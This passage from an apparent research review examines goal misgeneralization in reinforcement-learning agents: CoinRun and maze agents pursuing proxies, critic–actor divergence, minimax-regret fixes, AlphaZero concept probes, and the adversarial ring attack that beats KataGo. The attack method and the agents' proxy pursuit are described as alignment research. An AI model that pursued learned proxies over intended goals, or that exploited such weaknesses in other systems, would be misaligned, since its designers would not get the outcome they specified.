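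In three other games, the agent carried a glass of water to a goal. The water rippled while the agent moved and calmed when the agent stopped. Most successful recordings ended with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicted success, even though the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere.

Chen and colleagues found that differences in performance depended mainly on how many of five training runs learned the spurious goal. In a version of the water game with lava, the standard method averaged 8.7 points with a standard deviation of 12.8. Different runs of the same method on the same task could therefore learn different goals. This resembles the path-dependence Byrnes expects in learned values, although here it appeared in a learned reward function.

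Their remedy is to choose the comparisons that should most reduce the reward network's uncertainty and to arrange the recordings in a single ranking. This raised the average in the lava game to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation to 2.0. In the game where the goal's usual position was the spurious cue, the average rose from 3.5 to 7.2. The remedy made little difference in the key game or in another game where the agent had to find the right door.

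### How much of this evidence comes from world-model agents

The experiments with distractors used agents with learned world models, but the two preference studies used policies that learned by acting in the environment and received rewards from a separate network. The tests of StarWM, VIBES and CausalDreamer described here used backgrounds unrelated to reward, so they measured resistance to irrelevant distractors but not to spurious features that correlate with reward.

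*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained models to predict the movement of a simulated humanoid's knee. The models made smaller errors when the researchers hid inputs that were probably unrelated to the knee. Spurious inputs can therefore make a learned dynamics model less accurate, but the experiment doesn't show how they affect a reward predictor or a critic.

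World-model agents can make similar mistakes, since DreamerV3's reward predictor can also rely on any feature that correlates with reward. But it learns from a numerical reward at each step, which is more informative than a judgment about a whole recording. It also keeps receiving real rewards, which would expose a mistake like the spinning arm.

Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings, so it has no such protection during training. The preference studies are therefore a closer guide to Dreamer 4 than to DreamerV3. The brain-like AGI that Byrnes describes would be more like DreamerV3 in this respect, since its reward function is fixed code that keeps responding to real events. But continued reward would not correct a preference for the mug while the mug stayed next to the tray.

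The eight tasks in *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) could be a starting point for testing world-model agents directly. Each task has a spurious correlation that changes before agents are tested. The correlation is between something relevant and something irrelevant in four tasks, and between two relevant things in the other four.

An experimenter could run a simple version of this test in the robot scene by training DreamerV3 and VIBES with the mug always next to the tray, then showing their reward predictors and critics real images in which the two are apart. High ratings for a cube next to the mug would show that the agent relies on the mug as a spurious feature. The experimenter could also use a classifier to check whether each agent's latent state still contains the tray.

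## CoinRun and maze tests: agents that pursue a proxy goal

Several research groups have trained game-playing agents that make the same kind of mistake as the hypothetical robot that puts its cube next to the mug. Most of these agents learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free actor-critic method. They have no world model, so these experiments serve as a comparison for MuZero and DreamerV3.

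No published study appears to have repeated the CoinRun and maze tests with a MuZero- or Dreamer-type agent. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on CoinRun but did not report a test with the coin moved. Zhao studied impossible targets in planning agents, not proxies for reward.

### Moving the coin

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues ran the standard tests for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

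An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that only moved or jumped to the right, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent was better at getting past monsters and lava, which could explain the difference. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

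Varying the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably, and more variation helped further.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without any rewards from the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and an algorithm compared the new screens with the training data to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. When it maximized the average of the two candidates, which required no human choice, it got the coin in 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard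 for others to check.

### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a square region in that corner. As the region grew, agents found the cheese more often in fully random mazes, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large.

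In a second maze test, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that was placed randomly, so it could not rely on a fixed position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because the training reward was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape.

In the third game, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest takes one key to open. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found to open a chest. A value function that added a fixed amount for each key would therefore have predicted reward well. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of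 the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

A key is a means to the intended goal, unlike the corner of the maze. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy partly because it could make progress on it more often than on the intended goal.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also proposes a way to tell the pursuit of a proxy goal from incompetence. The method compares how probable the agent's path would be under a policy pursuing some goal and under a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this measure. A policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had a probability of 6.7%. The calculation is impractical in larger games because there are too many possible goals.

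### What the critic valued

The actor chose the moves in all these tests, whereas Byrnes's predictions are about the value function, or critic. Langosco and colleagues also tested the CoinRun critic, using 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

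This is direct evidence that the learned value function followed a proxy even though the reward function was correct. When the researchers mapped which parts of the screen influenced the critic's value estimate at the end of a level, the map highlighted the coin as well as the wall, though the wall at least as strongly. So the result doesn't quite show that the coin had no effect on the critic.

In the next test, the end wall was permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, even though in a typical episode the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. An actor that sought the situations its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through.

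The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value being next to the wall. The difference didn't show during training because every wall was solid, so an agent that kept moving right always ended up beside one. The critic's lower estimates beyond the wall may not be meaningful, since those screens were unlike any it had trained on. But the actor clearly wasn't following the critic's estimates.

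Correcting the critic might therefore not be enough, because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. Byrnes's system would choose plans by its critic's ratings. With the critic from this experiment, such an agent would probably have stayed at the wall, which is a different mistake from the one the actor made.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) offers a reason why the actor and critic might diverge. An ideal actor needs to distinguish situations only when the best actions differ, while an ideal critic must distinguish them whenever their values differ. On flat ground in CoinRun, for example, the best move is the same 3 steps from the coin as 30 steps from it, but the critic must distinguish the two positions because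 discounting makes a nearer coin worth more.

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen games, both with one network shared by the actor and critic and with a separate network for each. They measured how much information each network's internal activity carried.

| Information about | Change in the actor's network | Change in the critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
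| The value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one step to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two situations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The separate critic carried far more information about how situations follow one another, and the separate actor carried more information about actions. These results suggest that an actor and a critic trained on the same rewards will often rely on different features. However, Garcin and colleagues did not move any goals, so their results do not show that this specialization caused the disagreement in CoinRun.

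### Dividing the credit between coin and wall

A small calculation shows how a critic can end up favouring the wall when the coin predicts reward equally well. Suppose the value function is linear:

V = w_coin × (size of coin) + w_end × (size of level end)

The sizes represent how strongly each feature registers in the network. The end of the level has size 2 and the coin has size 1, since a wall covers more of the screen. Both weights start at 0. In every training example the two features appear together and the reward is 10. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the error and to the size of its feature:

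w ← w + η × (10 − V) × size

With η = 0.1, the error halves each time.

| Updates | w_coin | w_end | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 2 | 4 | 10 |

After training, the coin alone has a value of 1 × 2 = 2, and the end of the level alone has a value of 2 × 4 = 8. The end is twice as large but gets four times the value, because size affects both how fast the weight grows and how much that weight adds to the value. An agent choosing between the two at equal distances will go to the end.

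Any pair of weights with w_coin + 2 × w_end = 10 would have predicted the training rewards perfectly. One such pair is w_coin = 10 and w_end = 0, which assigns value only to the coin, as the designer intended. The learning rule reached w_coin = 2 and w_end = 4 because of where the weights started and how large the features were.

Suppose that 2% of examples separate the features. Half of these show the coin alone, with a reward of 10, and half show the end alone, with a reward of 0. Only a weight of 10 on the coin and 0 on the end fits all the examples, so the value function will eventually learn to value the coin. But it takes about 430 updates on average to halve the remaining error in the weights, compared with a single update at the start. If only 0.01% of examples separate the features, each halving takes about 87,000 updates. If a designer stopped training when the average error looked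 small, the value function would still value reaching the end.

In the real game, the critic was more one-sided than this calculation predicts. Adding a coin did not noticeably raise its estimates, possibly because the network had no usable representation of the coin.

### Whether the agent represents the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, which tested whether a CoinRun agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. The helper was a second agent trained with randomly placed coins. The first agent asked for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

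Trinh and colleagues then used levels with moved coins to train two policies that decided when to ask. One policy took the game screen as input, while the other took only the activity in the agent's penultimate layer, the last stage of processing before it chooses an action.

| Input to the help-seeking policy | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
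| Agent's internal activity | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The policy that saw the screen asked for help consistently when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy that saw the agent's internal state tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay, but its requests did not seem to depend on the coin's location. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

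If they are right, CoinRun is an example of Byrnes's claim that only concepts an agent already has can acquire value. In the linear calculation, a missing coin concept would count as a coin of size 0, so the end of the level would get the full value of 10.

The evidence is indirect, however, because Trinh and colleagues did not train a classifier to detect coins from the internal activity. Asking for help near ledges was a good strategy, so the help-seeking policy may not have needed any information about coins that the activity contained. They also tested only the penultimate layer.

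In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied another PPO agent, trained for about two billion steps on the original version of CoinRun. They found a coin feature earlier in its network, in the third of five convolutional layers. The feature influenced the critic. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the network mistook it for a coin, and the critic's estimate of the chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

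The two findings are compatible if the network detects coins in its middle layers but does not pass that information to the layer that chooses actions. The feature might also respond to coins only in their usual surroundings, since every coin in that agent's training lay at the end of a level. Hilton and colleagues found understandable features only in agents trained on many different levels. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

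Experiments on a maze agent show that having the right concept does not guarantee that an agent will pursue the right goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network from Langosco and colleagues' experiments that had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares nearest the top right corner. They found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's position. When they changed one of 32,768 activations, the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

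They also copied the activity of these channels from one maze to another. This changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The agent's choices therefore depended on its representation of the cheese, yet it still sometimes went to the corner instead.

Training probably explains why the maze agent could locate its goal when the CoinRun agent apparently could not. The cheese's position varied within its region during training, so the maze agent had to find it to get the reward, while the CoinRun agent only had to keep going right.

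In about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese separated from the route to the corner, the maze agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close to the point where the routes divided. An agent whose value function gives some credit to each goal would behave like this. In CoinRun, for example, if the coin is worth 2, the end of the level is worth 8 and the discount factor is 0.9, a nearby coin is the better choice when the end is at least 14 steps further away.

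Discounting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the maze agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. This suggests that seeing cheese nearby helped trigger the pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn et al.) also found that agents generally pursue a mixture of goals, so it may be a mistake to look for a single one. Subtle features of the environment seem to determine which goal they pursue at a given moment.

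### Training on the levels where an agent does worst

Random variation separates a goal from its proxy only if the designer happens to vary the right thing often enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that looks for the revealing levels automatically. It relies on regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

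regret = return of the best policy − return of this policy

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average training return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may produce this policy. If the cheese is always away from the corner after training, the policy could fail almost every time.

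The first theorem in the paper generalizes this example. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal, and β the share of such levels after training. In each of these levels, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses more than C. Suppose training guarantees only a policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after training and loses more than βC on average. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

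Minimax-regret training optimizes for the worst case instead of the average. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to do well on them. Against the policy that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any later mix of the same levels. Such a policy therefore cannot lose more than ε of return to goal misgeneralization.

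This guarantee assumes that the adversary can find or construct every relevant level and that the reward is correct in all of them. Its basic form also assumes that the agent can observe the whole level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with PPO agents in three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be before ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that pursued the intended goal.

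| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

They compared ordinary training with two approximations of the minimax method. One keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes new levels by randomly changing small parts of stored ones. Both worked in the corner game when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer. When ACCEL used the exact regret rather than an estimate, it prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

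A designer usually doesn't know the exact regret, because that requires knowing the best possible return in each level. The practical versions estimated it using the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. This failed badly in the keys game, where ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent that wastes time on keys may never get a high return in a level with few chests, so the estimated regret is low and the adversary doesn't select the level.

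The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were so rare that the adversary hardly ever found one. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such changes, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if none of the original levels were distinguishing. But someone still had to define changes that could, for example, move the cheese.

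### Predicting a goal from an agent's training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history can predict which goal it will pursue in new situations. Their PPO agents learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

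Training had not taught the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on some of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. They then looked for patterns in what the agents had come to value:

- Some features carried over more strongly than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross was the strongest feature of all.
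- Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked.
- If both objects shared a feature, its value grew, and the new feature of the second object gained much less value than it otherwise would have.

The preference for shape is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The difference might be due to the particular shapes and colours or to other training details. A general rule such as "agents prefer colour" is probably too simple.

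Brown and Young predict preferences with a model that has ten numbers per agent, one for each colour and shape. Training on an object raises the numbers for its features until the object's total value reaches a fixed target, and the numbers for more noticeable features rise faster. In its simplest form, the model uses the same calculation as the one for the coin and the wall.

The calculation also shows how an early value can block a later one. Suppose the agent that values the coin at 2 and the end of the level at 8 starts a second stage, where the coin is gone and a star of size 1 always appears at the end. The reward is still 10 and the end already accounts for 8, so the end and the star share an increase of only 2. The end rises to 9.6 and the star gets 0.4. If the agent had started the second stage from zero, the star would have been worth 2. The coin keeps its value of 2 because it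 never appears in the second stage.

Brown and Young fitted their model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. The model predicted the agents' preferences better than several alternatives, including one that considered only the last stage of training. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had a fairly small effect overall.

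These results support two of Byrnes's expectations, that values depend on what an agent learned early and that a proxy can stop an equally predictive feature from gaining value. The results come from small mazes, one type of network and a single run for each training history. Brown and Young also inferred values from the objects the agents reached, without examining the critics. That inference needs caution because the actor and critic disagreed in CoinRun.

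### Whether a richer world model would help

Because DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the screen, it would be more likely than a PPO agent to have a concept of the coin in CoinRun. If the PPO agent pursued a proxy goal because it lacked this concept, a world model might prevent this.

But the world model would also represent more proxies, such as the ground near the wall and the distance travelled. Suppose it adds two more features of size 2 that always accompany the end of the level. The linear value function then divides the 10 points among four features:

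| Features available | Value of the coin | Combined value of the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Level end only | 0 | 10 |
| Coin (size 1) and level end | 2 | 8 |
| Coin (size 1), level end and two more proxies | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Coin (size 2), level end and two more proxies | 2.5 | 7.5 |

When a richer world model represents the coin, the coin's learned value rises above zero, but each extra proxy reduces it. Representing the coin more strongly helps, but not enough to outweigh three proxies. Real value functions are not linear, so these numbers are only illustrative. The effect of a better world model may depend on how strongly it represents the intended concept compared with everything else that predicts reward. Reconstruction would favour the wall because it is biased toward large objects.

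Imagined experience would not resolve whether the coin or the wall earns the reward either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as one place where an agent could train on levels that separate the two. DreamerV3 might imagine a coin in the middle of a level, but the reward for touching it would come from a reward predictor trained on the same ambiguous recordings. If the predictor had learned to rely on the wall, the imagined coin would bring no reward, and training in imagination would reinforce the mistake. Predictions of when the episode ends would have the same problem, since touching the coin and reaching the wall always happened together in the recordings.

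A world model also needs varied training data. When Anand and colleagues trained MuZero to make additional predictions, its scores on new Procgen levels improved greatly if it had trained on 100 or more levels, but hardly at all if it had trained on only 10.

A world model should be more useful once the agent has evidence that the reward comes from the coin and not the wall. An agent that already represents coins only has to change how much it values them, while one without the concept must first learn to recognize them. An agent that kept learning after the coin moved would soon get this evidence, since even the crude policy in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment ran into the coin in more than half of the levels. The agent would also reach the end of many levels and find no reward there.

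To test this, an experimenter could train DreamerV3 and a PPO agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then move the coin and count how many new episodes each agent needs before it pursues the coin. The experimenter should record the ratings from both DreamerV3's reward predictor and its critic, because the actor and critic in CoinRun learned different proxies from the same rewards, and the reward predictor could learn a third.

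## Chess and Go: learned values when the rules are known

When DreamerV3 heads for an empty cave, it may have learned to value caves, or it may have predicted ore that isn't there. AlphaZero and KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, don't make that kind of false prediction, because they plan with the actual rules and so always compute the correct position after each move. Their value functions are still learned, so they serve as a control. If one of them misjudges a position, a faulty model of the game can't be the cause.

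The reward function also measures exactly what the designers want, which is for the program to win. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing.

The rules don't determine what the opponent will play, so the search uses the program's own policy for the opponent's moves, as if the opponent were a copy of the program.

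### Learning from the final result

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). It starts with random parameters and learns only from games against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined networks trained for a million updates of 4,096 positions each. AlphaZero ran 800 passes of tree search before every move.

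The training targets are the same as MuZero's in board games, so v moves towards the result of the game. If players in similar positions go on to win 70% of games, lose 20% and draw the rest, the best estimate is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The target is the undiscounted result and includes no value estimates, so a wrong value can't spread from one position to another as it can in temporal-difference learning.

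KataGo learns in much the same way. It also predicts other things, such as which player will own each point on the board, but these predictions only speed up training and are not used to choose moves.

### Reading chess concepts from the network

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns only from its own games forms concepts a chess player would recognize. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple example equals 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten formulas for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move).

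For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes to estimate it from the activity of each of the network's 20 main layers, at many stages of the network's training. A layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty pushed most of the probe's weights to zero. Such a simple probe can do little computation, so an accurate estimate suggests that the network already computes the concept. The positions came from human games, and the researchers tested the probes on positions not used to train them.

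During the first 16,000 updates, probes could predict almost nothing about Stockfish's overall score from the network. By 64,000 updates, probes from the tenth layer onwards predicted it with an R² above 0.75. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 updates, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network apparently computes at least one move ahead even without search.

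Some concepts, particularly ones about pawns, remained hard to read. The network may still have represented them. A board has many pawns, so information about them may be spread over more activations than the penalty allowed a probe to use.

### From counting pieces to judging attacks

McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the concepts themselves:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

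Each c is the score of one concept in the position, each w is that concept's fitted weight, and tanh maps the weighted sum to the range from −1 to 1. For example, if a knight has a weight of 0.6 and a pawn 0.2, a player who is a knight ahead but two pawns behind has a sum of 0.2, and the predicted value is tanh(0.2), or about 0.20.

One version used only the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece as concepts. By 128,000 updates, the fitted weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Another version used broader Stockfish concepts. Material, the overall worth of a player's pieces, began to predict AlphaZero's values at about 16,000 updates. King safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 or later.

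Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, saw the same order in the games. He had read samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. After 16,000 updates, AlphaZero evaluated material only crudely. After 32,000, it evaluated material well but underestimated opponents who gave up pieces for a long-term attack. By 128,000, it could often predict which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted the sacrificed pieces, defended and won.

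Material is a proxy for winning, much as keys were a proxy for opening chests. AlphaZero's value function relied on material heavily early in training and less heavily later. Once some versions could win by sacrificing pieces, self-play produced games in which the player with less material won, and these games presumably corrected the value function. The standard CoinRun levels contained no such counterexamples.

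### Concepts the network may not use

These results show that values trained only on wins and losses can come to correlate with recognizable concepts such as material, but not that the network computes its values from those concepts. A player with an extra queen usually wins, so any accurate forecast of the result will rise with material, however the network computes it.

Probes have the same weakness, because they can pick up something correlated with a concept instead of the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's estimate of the Stockfish score was furthest off. In 12 of them the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The probe was apparently picking up an evaluation that already accounted for the capture, whereas Stockfish's formula leaves such captures to its search.

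A better test would change only one concept and see whether the value changes, but in chess this is often impossible. For instance, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Researchers can edit the network's activity instead, but this may produce internal states unlike any that occur in real games.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a study in which disabling one component of the chess network Maia-3 showed that the component suppressed aimless knight moves. It also cites evidence that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, learns to look ahead within its network. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned preferences for certain moves can override this look-ahead, so a network does not always act on the useful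 things it computes.

AlphaZero also has concepts that human players lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted some of them from AlphaZero's internal activity, keeping only those that another AI could learn and that were new compared with human games. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts. A list of human concepts therefore does not fully describe what AlphaZero values.

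*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the earlier study used only standard chess positions. The 2025 paper examines a different network, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places.

### A ring of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a connected group is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker program to find positions that KataGo misjudges. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

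An earlier attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attack worked mainly when KataGo played without search, and a hand-written rule against such passes stopped it completely.

The new attacker found a deeper weakness. It builds a small group, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually has several chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the attacker captures it. The table shows how often this worked against KataGo without the rule on passing.

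| KataGo's search passes per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 search passes per move. With 10 million, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The attacker reached only a novice's rank on a public server and lost to amateurs, so it wasn't beating KataGo through general skill at Go.

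The attack also worked, though much less often, against two programs the attacker had never trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People can use it more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

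The weakness is narrow, since even the best human player needs a head start to beat KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reported that his win in the second game was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game. Shin had a two-stone head start in that game and in the decider, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026). A player who knows how to exploit the weakness can still win after giving KataGo a head start.

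Ke Jie, a leading Chinese professional who once lost to AlphaGo, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the top programs by playing chaotically, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his remarks but gives no game records.

### Certain of winning until the capture

KataGo's win estimates suggest that it badly misjudges these positions. For most of a typical losing game, it put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the attacker captured the ring. In one of Pelrine's games, KataGo could no longer save the ring by move 189, but it played on for nearly 50 more moves.

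Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed only in whether a single stone completed the ring or broke it. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This links the error to a specific part of the network, though it doesn't explain what that part computes.

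Ordinary but rare patterns can also cause errors. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examined a problem in which Black can save a group by letting White capture some stones and then recapturing. In one position, an AlphaZero-type network rated White's prospects at 0.99, almost the maximum, but the researchers describe its judgments there as the opposite of the truth. They suspect that the pattern was too rare in the training data.

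KataGo's value function learns to predict games between two copies of itself, so its confidence may have been justified for those games. If the opposing copy would also overlook the capture, a 99% chance of winning could be the right forecast for self-play and wrong only against this attacker. But KataGo later learned to resist the original attack by training on self-play games that began with rings on the board, so the copies must have captured such rings at least some of the time. Having the original KataGo play itself from these positions would show how much of the error this explains.

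### What more search repairs

A search with the true rules can correct a wrong value if it looks far enough ahead. Once the ring has been captured, KataGo's value function correctly predicts a loss, and the search passes this estimate back to the earlier moves. But if every branch stops before the capture, all the estimates are too high.

Wang and colleagues tested this on positions from ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 passes per move. They took the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won.

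| Search passes | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These positions came from games against an early attacker, which had trained only against light search. The final attacker had trained against search of up to 131,072 passes and set its traps further ahead. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million passes, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. If each turn offers five plausible moves, looking two moves further ahead means examining 25 times as many sequences.

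The researchers then took five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million passes per move and gave it a billion passes for each. It still chose a losing move in all five. More search makes a given trap easier to escape, but an attacker can set a deeper one.

A search designed to prove a result can do better on small problems. In the life-and-death study, the solvers settled the problem with the misjudged position after 522,342 steps in one version and 46,557 in another. The problem was only whether one group could survive, not who would win on a whole board.

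### The right goal, badly estimated

KataGo seems to fail because it doesn't foresee the loss, not because it pursues a goal other than winning. It rates the position correctly after the capture, and it usually switches to a winning move when its search reaches far enough. The CoinRun critic, by contrast, assigned no noticeable value to a coin in plain view.

Even if we say that KataGo has learned to value groups that look safe as a proxy for groups that are safe, its loss of the ring doesn't fit goal misgeneralization, which requires competent pursuit of the proxy. KataGo leaves the stones undefended and doesn't compete for anything else while it loses them.

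This still counts as a failure of inner alignment under Byrnes's broader definition, because KataGo's values don't match the reward it will get. It is also good evidence for the prediction that values become unreliable in unfamiliar situations. KataGo is given the rules, so the errors can only come from its learned judgment of positions and moves, whereas MuZero's could also have come from its learned model.

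The attack does not measure how often KataGo makes such errors, because the attacker was designed to find its worst mistakes. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before.

### Training against the attack

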